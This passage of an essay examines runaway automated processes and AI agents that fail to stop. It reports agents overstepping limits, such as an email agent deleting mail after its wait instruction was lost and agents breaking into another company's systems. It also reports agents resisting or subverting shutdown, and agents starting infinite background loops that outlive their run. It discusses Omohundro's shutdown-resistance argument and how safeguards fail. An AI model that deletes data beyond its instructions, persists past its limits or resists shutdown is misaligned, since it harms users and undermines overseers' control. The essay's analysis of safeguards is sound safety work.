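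Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but some mail probably survived, because one command in the screenshot covered only emails that were older than 15 February and not on a list of emails to keep. The command moved emails to the trash, so Yue may have been able to recover many of them.

The agent would have stopped without her intervention once it had deleted all the old mail in the inbox, but by then the damage would have been complete.

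Yue had tried to keep a human in the loop by telling the agent to wait, but her instruction was only text in the agent's history, so compaction could remove it. RepricerExpress's minimum prices failed in a similar way, because the software that set the prices also had to enforce the minimums. If Yue's email account had allowed the agent to read mail but not delete it, losing the instruction would have done little harm. Her messages telling the agent to stop were also only text, but killing its processes worked regardless of how the model responded.

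### Agents that answered each other

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to trap OpenClaw agents in endless loops. In one attempt, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. This is like Anna and Ben's mail loop but with longer replies, and the follow-up questions gave each agent something to answer every time.

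The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. The paper describes it in one place as ongoing and in another as having continued for over a week before the agents' owner intervened. The cost was probably small, since 60,000 tokens over nine days is very little for an agent. The agents were following an instruction that had no end point, and neither had malfunctioned.

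The other three attempts show that agents often stop by themselves. Ash was told to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and it finished after about three minutes. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux, and ended the conversation after about six minutes.

In the remaining attempt, the researcher asked Ash to keep updating a file and monitoring it for changes. Ash wrote two small programs, both infinite loops, started them and said that the setup was complete. A limit on Ash's steps would not have stopped the loops, because Ash had already finished and they were running separately. Similarly, during the nine-day exchange, Flux scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash, and anyone who ended the conversation would also have had to find that job to stop it.

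Shapira and colleagues got the idea from an earlier incident in which two agents seemed unable to stop talking to each other. The owner panicked and took Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages, so the conversation would have stopped if the user had stopped prompting them. A person who intervenes before diagnosing the problem will sometimes shut down a system that was not running away.

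Agents can also keep talking to each other without anyone planning it. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices, and a second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had been "dreamily chatting all night" about things like "eternal transcendence".

In the published extract, the agents repeatedly announced that their work was over. Cash declared an "ultimate final achievement", and Claudius replied with an "ultimate final confirmation". An agent working alone can end its run by declaring the task complete, but here each declaration was also a message to another agent, which could answer it. The agents reported a duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes, though this seems to refer to a run of business success rather than to the chat. Anthropic doesn't give the cost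 or explain what ended the conversation on any particular night. It eventually stopped the behavior with "more aggressive prompting", which in effect gave the agents a better stopping rule.

### A bill of almost $500

In *AI makes mistakes, too*, the technology journalist Reed Albergotti (2026) writes that he asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive an ambitious project on a computer at home. The agent began reviewing the same data over and over, and the loop cost him money. He was travelling in Europe for two weeks with a poor connection and did not check on it.

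He had paid for his use of Codex in advance, so the agent would have had to stop when his credit ran out, but his account automatically bought another $5 of credit whenever the balance ran low. He had never set a limit on these purchases. OpenAI charged him more than 20 times on some days, and about 100 top-ups brought the bill to just under $500.

Albergotti noticed the charges when he got home, though he doesn't describe how he halted the agent. Codex's explanation was that it had taken his instructions "too literally". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible but false account of its behaviour. Almost all of the delay in stopping the agent came before he noticed the charges, as with the fly book, but this time every repetition cost money.

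### How often agents repeat themselves

Published incidents do not show how common such loops are, but researchers have measured repetition in experiments. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted a loop whenever an agent repeated an earlier tool call exactly and got the same result. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit a series of servers. It searched for the next unvisited server but did not mark the result as visited, so each search returned the same server.

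In one test, agents attempted 300 tasks that each required many tool calls. An agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29.0 percent of tasks when its full history was available, and in 57.3 percent when it had to summarise its history after every 4,096 tokens or so.

To find out why, the researchers took 300 summarised histories and made two versions of each, one with a record of the latest tool call and one without. The agent immediately repeated that call 3.3 percent of the time when the record was there and 48.8 percent of the time when it was missing. Losing the record therefore explains many of the loops but not all, because in about a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still recorded word for word in its history.

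A single repeated call was enough to count as a loop, so most of these loops were not runaway processes. Runs with a loop contained 6.5 repeated calls on average and failed more often than runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model from Google, 48 percent of looping runs failed, compared with 12 percent of the others. This does not prove that loops cause failure, because a hard task could easily cause both.

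Chen, Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer actions that had broken a loop over actions that had continued it. The share of tasks with loops fell from 57.3 to 6.1 percent, and the average number of steps fell from 15 to fewer than 5. But the agent's success rate only rose from 25.1 to 25.9 percent, so the loops seem to have mostly been wasted steps on tasks this model would have failed anyway. The same training raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

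### Evidence that a task is impossible

An agent may repeat itself because it fails to recognise that it is making no progress, or it may recognise this and carry on. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found the second problem in small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They could tell that their search results were useless, but this mostly did not make them stop searching. The paper's remedy is to have the surrounding program count consecutive results that the model judges useless and end the search at a set number.

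Newer and larger models have a similar problem. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models software repairs that they could not complete without outside help, for example because they had no permission to change the faulty file. Each run could last up to 80 steps. In 98.6 percent of runs, the agent found enough evidence that it needed help, on average after seven or eight steps. It then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0 percent of runs continued to the limit.

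OpenAI's two GPT-5.6 models always stopped before the limit, and the two Qwen3-Coder models nearly always did, while Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually reached it. This kind of persistence is therefore not inevitable in language-model agents.

The researchers then added a tool for calling a human, with instructions on when to use it, and the share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7 percent. The agents could already end a run and mark the work as unverified, but an explicit way to report being stuck apparently made them much more likely to stop.

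The tool also made a few agents give up too soon. In ten runs, the agent stopped and called for help over a temporary fault that cleared after two failed attempts. Nine of these runs used the same GPT-5.6 model. An agent that stops at the first sign of trouble needs a person nearly as often as one that never stops, so developers cannot solve the problem just by making agents less persistent.

### Limits on steps, time and money

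Since the model's judgement is unreliable, developers usually add limits in the surrounding program or in the accounts that the agent uses.

| Limit | What happens when the agent reaches it | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum steps | The program ends the run | A few very harmful steps, or other programs the agent has started |
| Maximum time | The program ends the run | Harm done quickly |
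| Spending cap | The provider refuses further requests | Harm that costs little, such as deleting email |
| Spending alert | The owner gets a message and the agent continues | Everything that happens before the owner responds |
| Repetition check | The program blocks the action, ends the run or asks the user | Loops in which each action is slightly different |
| Approval before an action | The program waits for a person | Actions that the person approves by habit |

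A provider's "budget" setting may be either a cap or an alert, so the owner has to find out what happens when spending reaches that amount. An alert leaves the agent running, as PMON did at Knight, and would have helped Albergotti only if he had read it while travelling. A cap on his automatic top-ups would have worked without his reading anything. But a cap can interrupt useful work, which is probably why some owners prefer an alert.

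A step limit has to leave room for ordinary tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 25 steps as an example and warns that a hard limit loses work on tasks that need more. It recommends combining the limit with a check for repeated actions and a way to return partial results to the user. In the repair experiment, 98.5 percent of the runs without a lasting obstacle finished within the 80-step limit. The blocked agents needed only about a tenth of that many steps to discover that they were stuck.

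A repetition check can block repeated actions without changing the model. Chen, Singh and colleagues tried one that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead. Qwen3-8B still issued a call it had already made in 71.3 percent of tasks, about as often as without the check. These calls waste the agent's steps, but the check keeps it from sending the same email or payment twice.

Software for building agents already includes many of these limits, but developers can leave them out or put them in the wrong place. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeatedly call a model or tool without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops by hand, in 47 projects. Of these, 17 retried after an error with no maximum number of attempts, and another 14 were conversations between agents with no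 limit on turns.

One of the loops was in a virtual assistant published by the chip company Nvidia. If the model returned an empty answer, the program added a request to "Respond with a real output" and called the model again. If the model had kept returning empty answers, the program would have kept running, and the model would have had a longer history to read on each call.

Fewer than 1 percent of the projects had a confirmed loop, but the true share must be higher. The scan covered only Python programs that used certain common tools, and a later check found seven loops it had missed. But these are flaws in code, not observed failures. A loop without a limit does no harm as long as the model eventually gives the answer that ends it.

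Hou and colleagues recommend that makers of agent software build in default limits covering the whole loop, so that safety doesn't depend on every developer remembering to add one. Default limits would help in cases like Albergotti's, where the owner could have set a limit but never did. They would not have saved Yue's email, because an agent can empty an inbox in very few steps.

### The European stop-control duty

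Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to watch for anomalies, disregard or reverse the system's output, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

Stopping a process does not always leave the system in a safe state. The cut-out switches on the Ethiopian 737 stopped MCAS immediately but left the stabilizer in a position from which the crew could not recover. Killing every process on a computer, as Yue did, is acceptable when an agent is sorting email but could be dangerous when an agent is halfway through a change to a power grid.

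The duty to make monitoring possible matters as much as the stop button, because nobody presses the button until they know something is wrong. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not find out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

Article 14 would probably not cover the email, shop and coding agents described above, because high-risk systems are mainly those used in sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, or as safety components in regulated products. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

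## What these failures show about risk from systems without goals

According to the deflationary view of AI, present systems have no minds, beliefs or goals of their own. It is tempting to conclude that such systems cannot be very dangerous. Knight Capital's order router and the two Amazon pricing rules suggest an argument against that conclusion:

1. The router and the pricing rules had no minds or goals.
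2. They did serious harm, or could have done.
3. Nothing in them would have stopped them in time.
4. So the deflationary view, even if it is true, does not remove this kind of risk.

A single example is enough to establish that a system without goals can cause harm. This conclusion leaves open how often such failures happen and how bad they can get.

Only Knight's case is good evidence of serious harm, since hardly anyone lost money on the fly book. The trim software on the Boeing 737 MAX is a better example than either. Like Knight's router, it had no mind, and it helped cause crashes that killed 346 people. Still, none of these failures came close to a global disaster. They show that systems without goals can cause serious accidents, but whether such a system could do much more damage depends on what people connect it to.

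The missing stopping rules were ordinary engineering mistakes. Knight could have kept Power Peg's count working, and either bookseller could have set a maximum price. But this doesn't help a defender of the deflationary view, because the systems had no goals and still lacked these limits.

### Is following a rule already a goal?

Whether these systems had goals depends on what counts as a goal. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His definition doesn't depend on what the goal is or how the system works inside.

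Bordeebook's pricing rule does not meet this definition. It kept marking up a competitor's price even after the resulting price had made a sale practically impossible. The seller presumably wanted to sell books, but the rule set prices without regard to their likely effect on sales.

Knight's router comes closer to having a goal, because it chose among trading venues and so could reach the same end by more than one route. Someone could reasonably say it had the minimal goal of filling the customer's order. But in 2012 Power Peg kept trading long after the order was full, which does not fit that goal well. The only evidence that its goal had become to keep trading would be that it kept trading.

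If we count goals in the thin sense, the router had one, but so does a thermostat and so does any AI system that works through a list of tasks, which would make the deflationary view false. The view is plausible only if "goal" has a richer sense, in which a system represents an outcome and picks its actions because they lead there. The router had no goal in that sense, so the argument holds. To reject the argument, a defender of the view would have to use the thin sense for the router and the rich sense for AI.

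### Resistance to being stopped

A stronger objection is that the argument is correct but of little use for understanding the dangers of AI. Power Peg did not resist being shut off, so people could end the failure as soon as they found the right control. The most serious AI scenarios involve a system that acts to keep itself running.

The classic version of this worry is Omohundro's argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. It would do so without any fear of death, because it ranks its actions by how many games they will help it win, and it can't win any while switched off.

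Suppose the operator plans to turn the robot off in an hour, and the robot could win five games before then. If it spends the hour disabling the switch instead, it gives up those five games but has a chance p of winning 100 games later. Disabling the switch wins more games on average if p is greater than 5 percent. Power Peg could not have made this comparison, because it had no estimate of what would happen after someone disconnected it.

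The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that a system can advance by continuing to run. Omohundro also expected the robot to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, because both would help it play more chess. The idea that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful is now called instrumental convergence. In his talk, Omohundro adds that a capable system would treat any barrier its designers put up as a problem to solve.

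Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* disputes this, arguing that the idea relies too heavily on an analogy with living things, which evolved to survive. According to the article, properly designed AI systems have conditional goals under outside control, so they need not develop a drive to survive. Omohundro would agree with part of this, since he defines his "drives" as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The disagreement is therefore largely about how hard they are to counteract. The wording of the condition matters a good deal, because a robot told to win as many games as possible until it receives a stop command can still win more games by keeping the command from arriving.

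A news summary quoted in Clarke (2025), *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior*, reports that several advanced models have sometimes resisted or subverted shutdown commands in controlled experiments, even when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

The objection correctly distinguishes a failure like Knight's, where the time to intervention depends on people and their equipment, from a system that resists and can itself lengthen that time. Knight's losses are not evidence that an AI system would try to delay intervention. The claim that present AI systems will not resist being shut down is consistent with the whole numbered argument, but it doesn't show that human intervention will be enough whenever a system does not resist.

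### Too late, or in the wrong direction

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, argued that machines may act too fast for people to correct them. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but they may take longer to understand it than the machine takes to do it. Their criticism could then come long after it was useful, much as a driver may see a wall and still hit it before braking.

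Wiener was writing mainly about machines that learn, such as the checkers programs of the time that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. But his point about speed also applies to machines that don't learn or have goals. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

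A slow process can still run away if it acts faster than people learn that something is wrong. A bottle factory works slowly compared with a trading firm, but it can keep making bottles before anyone learns that they aren't selling. The fly book's price changed only once a day, yet it kept rising for weeks before its sellers caught it. Bostrom's point that events like the 2010 flash crash can happen too quickly for people to respond covers only processes that are fast in absolute terms.

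People can also intervene in time but do the wrong thing. Wiener compares the problem to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his body. An operator may have working controls but lack information about how to use them. Knight's engineers had this problem during their failed repair, as did the 737 crews when they adjusted the trim to counter the software.

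Sometimes nobody is watching, as with Albergotti's coding agent, or staff are unsure when to step in, as at Knight. Having a person approve each action may not help either. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), points out that operators can come to trust a system so much that they authorise its mistakes out of habit.

### When other people depend on the process

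Stopping a process can also do harm, so it is worthwhile only if the process would do more harm by continuing to run. For Power Peg, the harm from stopping was tiny compared with the losses. It is much greater for a faulty pump that is also keeping a patient alive, or for a cloud service that thousands of companies use. It can also grow as more people come to rely on the process, so a shutdown that would have been easy in the first year may do too much harm to consider by the tenth.

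The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes an extreme version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his fictional "Production Web", companies use AI to automate their management because they would otherwise fall behind their competitors. They increasingly trade with one another and need people less. They also supply people with cheap goods, so for a long time it is hard to show that they are doing harm. When some people ask for a shutdown, governments find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies "and the people depending on them to survive". Eventually, the companies use up resources that people need to live.

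In these cases, much of the resistance to a shutdown comes from people with ordinary reasons to object. A process that many people depend on can therefore be as hard to turn off as Omohundro's robot, even if it has no drive to keep running.

### Processes that outlast their parts

Critch's main claim is about processes that keep going no matter which agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. The leader may change several times. Critch notes that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one member.

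Critch tells the Production Web story in several versions. AI replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and in a third, banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. Competitive pressure leads to the same result each time. He concludes that shutting down or fixing a particular AI system or company may not be enough, and that people may have to change the conditions under which the companies compete. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains that the outcome in such cases depends more on roles, such as producer and consumer, than on who fills them.

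This makes it harder to distinguish a runaway process from a system that pursues a goal. Critch deliberately avoids calling these processes agents, and competitive pressure has no mind. Yet if one company drops out, another takes its place, so the process can continue by another route, which Power Peg could not do. The fly book's pricing loop, by comparison, ended as soon as one of its two sellers left.

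The Production Web is a story, so it is weak evidence. If each company's software did what its owners wanted, owners who were running short of food would presumably tell it to produce more. Perhaps owners gradually give up the power to redirect their software, because checking its decisions takes time that competitors don't spend. Companies do sometimes weaken their checks for this reason, as some trading firms admitted in interviews with the Chicago Fed. But Critch's story ends in human extinction, which would require many such concessions that nobody manages to reverse. The narrower point that removing one participant may not stop a process is much easier to accept.

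Critch's other story, a "flash war", is about two countries that try to deter each other with systems for detecting an attack. In one version, each system retaliates automatically. In the other, people watch the system and have public instructions to retaliate if it reports an attack. In both versions, a malfunction starts a catastrophic war. Unlike a computer, the people could refuse to retaliate, but the threat deters only if the other side expects them to obey. A human in the loop adds little safety if the arrangement depends on that person never using their own judgment.

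### The case for ordinary safety engineering

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), are more optimistic. They think that people can control advanced AI in much the same ways as other technologies. They don't rely on a person approving every action, because they expect that person to become a rubber stamp or the company to lose out to a less careful competitor. Nor do they rely on giving the AI the right values. They favour methods from ordinary engineering, among them:

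- fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state by default;
- circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges;
- least privilege, which gives a system access only to what it needs for its task;
- reversible actions, so that people can undo a mistake;
- monitoring, so that people can step in when a system departs from its expected behaviour.

Narayanan and Kapoor also answer Wiener. They think few real tasks need superhuman speed, and that for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for the fast part and keep control of the whole. The five-second pause in E-mini trading is a good example of such a tool. But Knight's order router was also a narrow automated tool, and its speed was the problem, so this answer works only if some of the fast tools are there to stop the others.

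The failures of systems without goals mostly support the listed methods, since simple limits or narrower access would have contained several of these failures. None of the methods requires a theory of the system's goals, and a system that doesn't resist won't try to get around them.

"AI as Normal Technology" is less convincing about testing. It argues that a system which took its instructions too literally would fail in less important work long before anyone trusted it with serious decisions. That may be true of an AI that cannot understand a request to fetch some paperclips. But Power Peg's broken count caused no trouble for seven years, and each of the two pricing rules would have worked well against most other sellers. These faults appeared only in a particular combination of circumstances, so success in less important work did not reveal them.

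Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish accidents from misalignment, in which a system works as designed or commanded but the design or command doesn't match what people intended. By that definition, the fly book was a harmless case of misalignment that involved no mind. They regard *catastrophic* misalignment as speculative, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero.

*AI as Normal Technology* names some conditions under which its optimism could fail. One is a company so large that its mistakes reach almost everyone, for example through an agent that controls nearly every consumer device. The essay also leaves out military AI, so it does not address the autonomous weapons Scharre describes or a flash war. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes, among other things, the essay's claim that controls are enough without alignment. That dispute matters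 most for systems that might work around their controls.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy write in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that Perrow showed major accidents are nearly unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems that run for long enough. If he is right, adding safeguards will not make such a system safe, even if it has no goals, because its parts can interact in ways that nobody foresaw.

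Maas applies this to AI and argues that safety measures can themselves cause accidents. A monitor or an automatic fail-safe is another part that can fail unnoticed or react unexpectedly. It can also make a fault harder to locate, and it may encourage people to take more risks because they feel protected. Among the earlier cases, Amazon's automatic failover removed healthy machines during the October 2025 outage, and faulty price bands paused trading in June 2024 in shares that had nothing wrong with them.

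Critch suggests that such complexity builds up because tightly coupled parts often cause problems that engineers solve with more tight coupling, which makes further repairs more likely to be needed.

But a safeguard that sometimes causes accidents may still be worth having. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of a major accident each year, and a new guard prevents nine in ten of these accidents but has a 0.2 percent chance each year of causing one itself. The yearly risk falls to about 0.3 percent, and the chance of at least one accident in 50 years falls from just under 40 percent to about 14 percent. The engineers would be right to install the guard, even though Perrow would be right that some risk remained. The decision is harder in practice because nobody knows the 0.2 percent figure in advance, since it comes from interactions that the engineers failed to predict.

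A simple guard outside the process should be less likely to fail through interactions with other parts of the system than an elaborate one inside it. The counter in an internet packet interacts with almost nothing else, but Amazon's failover relied on health checks that the outage had made unreliable.

Maas thinks AI systems may be even more prone to such accidents than nuclear power or aviation, because their workings are often opaque and they can act so fast that errors are hard to stop in time. He expects the worst problems in competitive settings such as battlefields, where speed is an advantage and an adversary may be trying to deceive the system. But he thinks a human in the loop can be a fairly effective safeguard when people carry out the decisions slowly, as when a court has time to check a prison sentence recommended by software.

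Social scientists have studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carrier crews, which run hazardous operations with few serious accidents. Their record suggests that good habits and training can greatly reduce the accidents Perrow expected. Critch agrees with the computer scientist Tom Dietterich that people working on AI should learn from these organisations. But a carrier's crew can practise the same operations every day, and it is unclear how well their methods would work for software that a company replaces every few months.

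### The failures nobody hears about

All of these arguments rely on well-known failures, which are a biased sample. When an automatic guard stops a runaway process in its first second, there is usually no loss to report. Few of the errant algorithms in the Chicago Fed's interviews became public, and Citigroup's blocks probably became known only because part of the mistaken order got past them.

The bias could be large. Suppose there are 1,000 runaway processes, of which automatic guards stop 900 within seconds and people stop the other 100 after minutes or hours. If 1 percent of the short failures and 30 percent of the long ones become public, readers will hear of 9 stopped by guards and 30 stopped by people. People will seem to have stopped about 77 percent of runaway processes, when they stopped only 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but any large difference in publicity would have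 a similar effect.

Famous cases therefore probably overstate how often people end such failures. They also make people look slower than they are, because a failure that an alert operator ends in ten seconds is forgotten too. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since many of the failures stopped by the ordinary guards they recommend go unnoticed. It does not affect the numbered argument, for which one real case is enough.

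Looking only at famous cases can also leave out harmful failures, such as a process that overcharges people slightly for years without anyone noticing. Maas adds that it may be unclear what a near-accident would look like in an opaque AI system, so operators could miss the warning. Companies that do see one may keep quiet to meet a deadline or to avoid revealing how their system works. Stock markets are unusual because traders can see every pause in trading of a share, and researchers can count the pauses. Most other automated systems, including AI agents, have no public record of how often their safeguards have been triggered.
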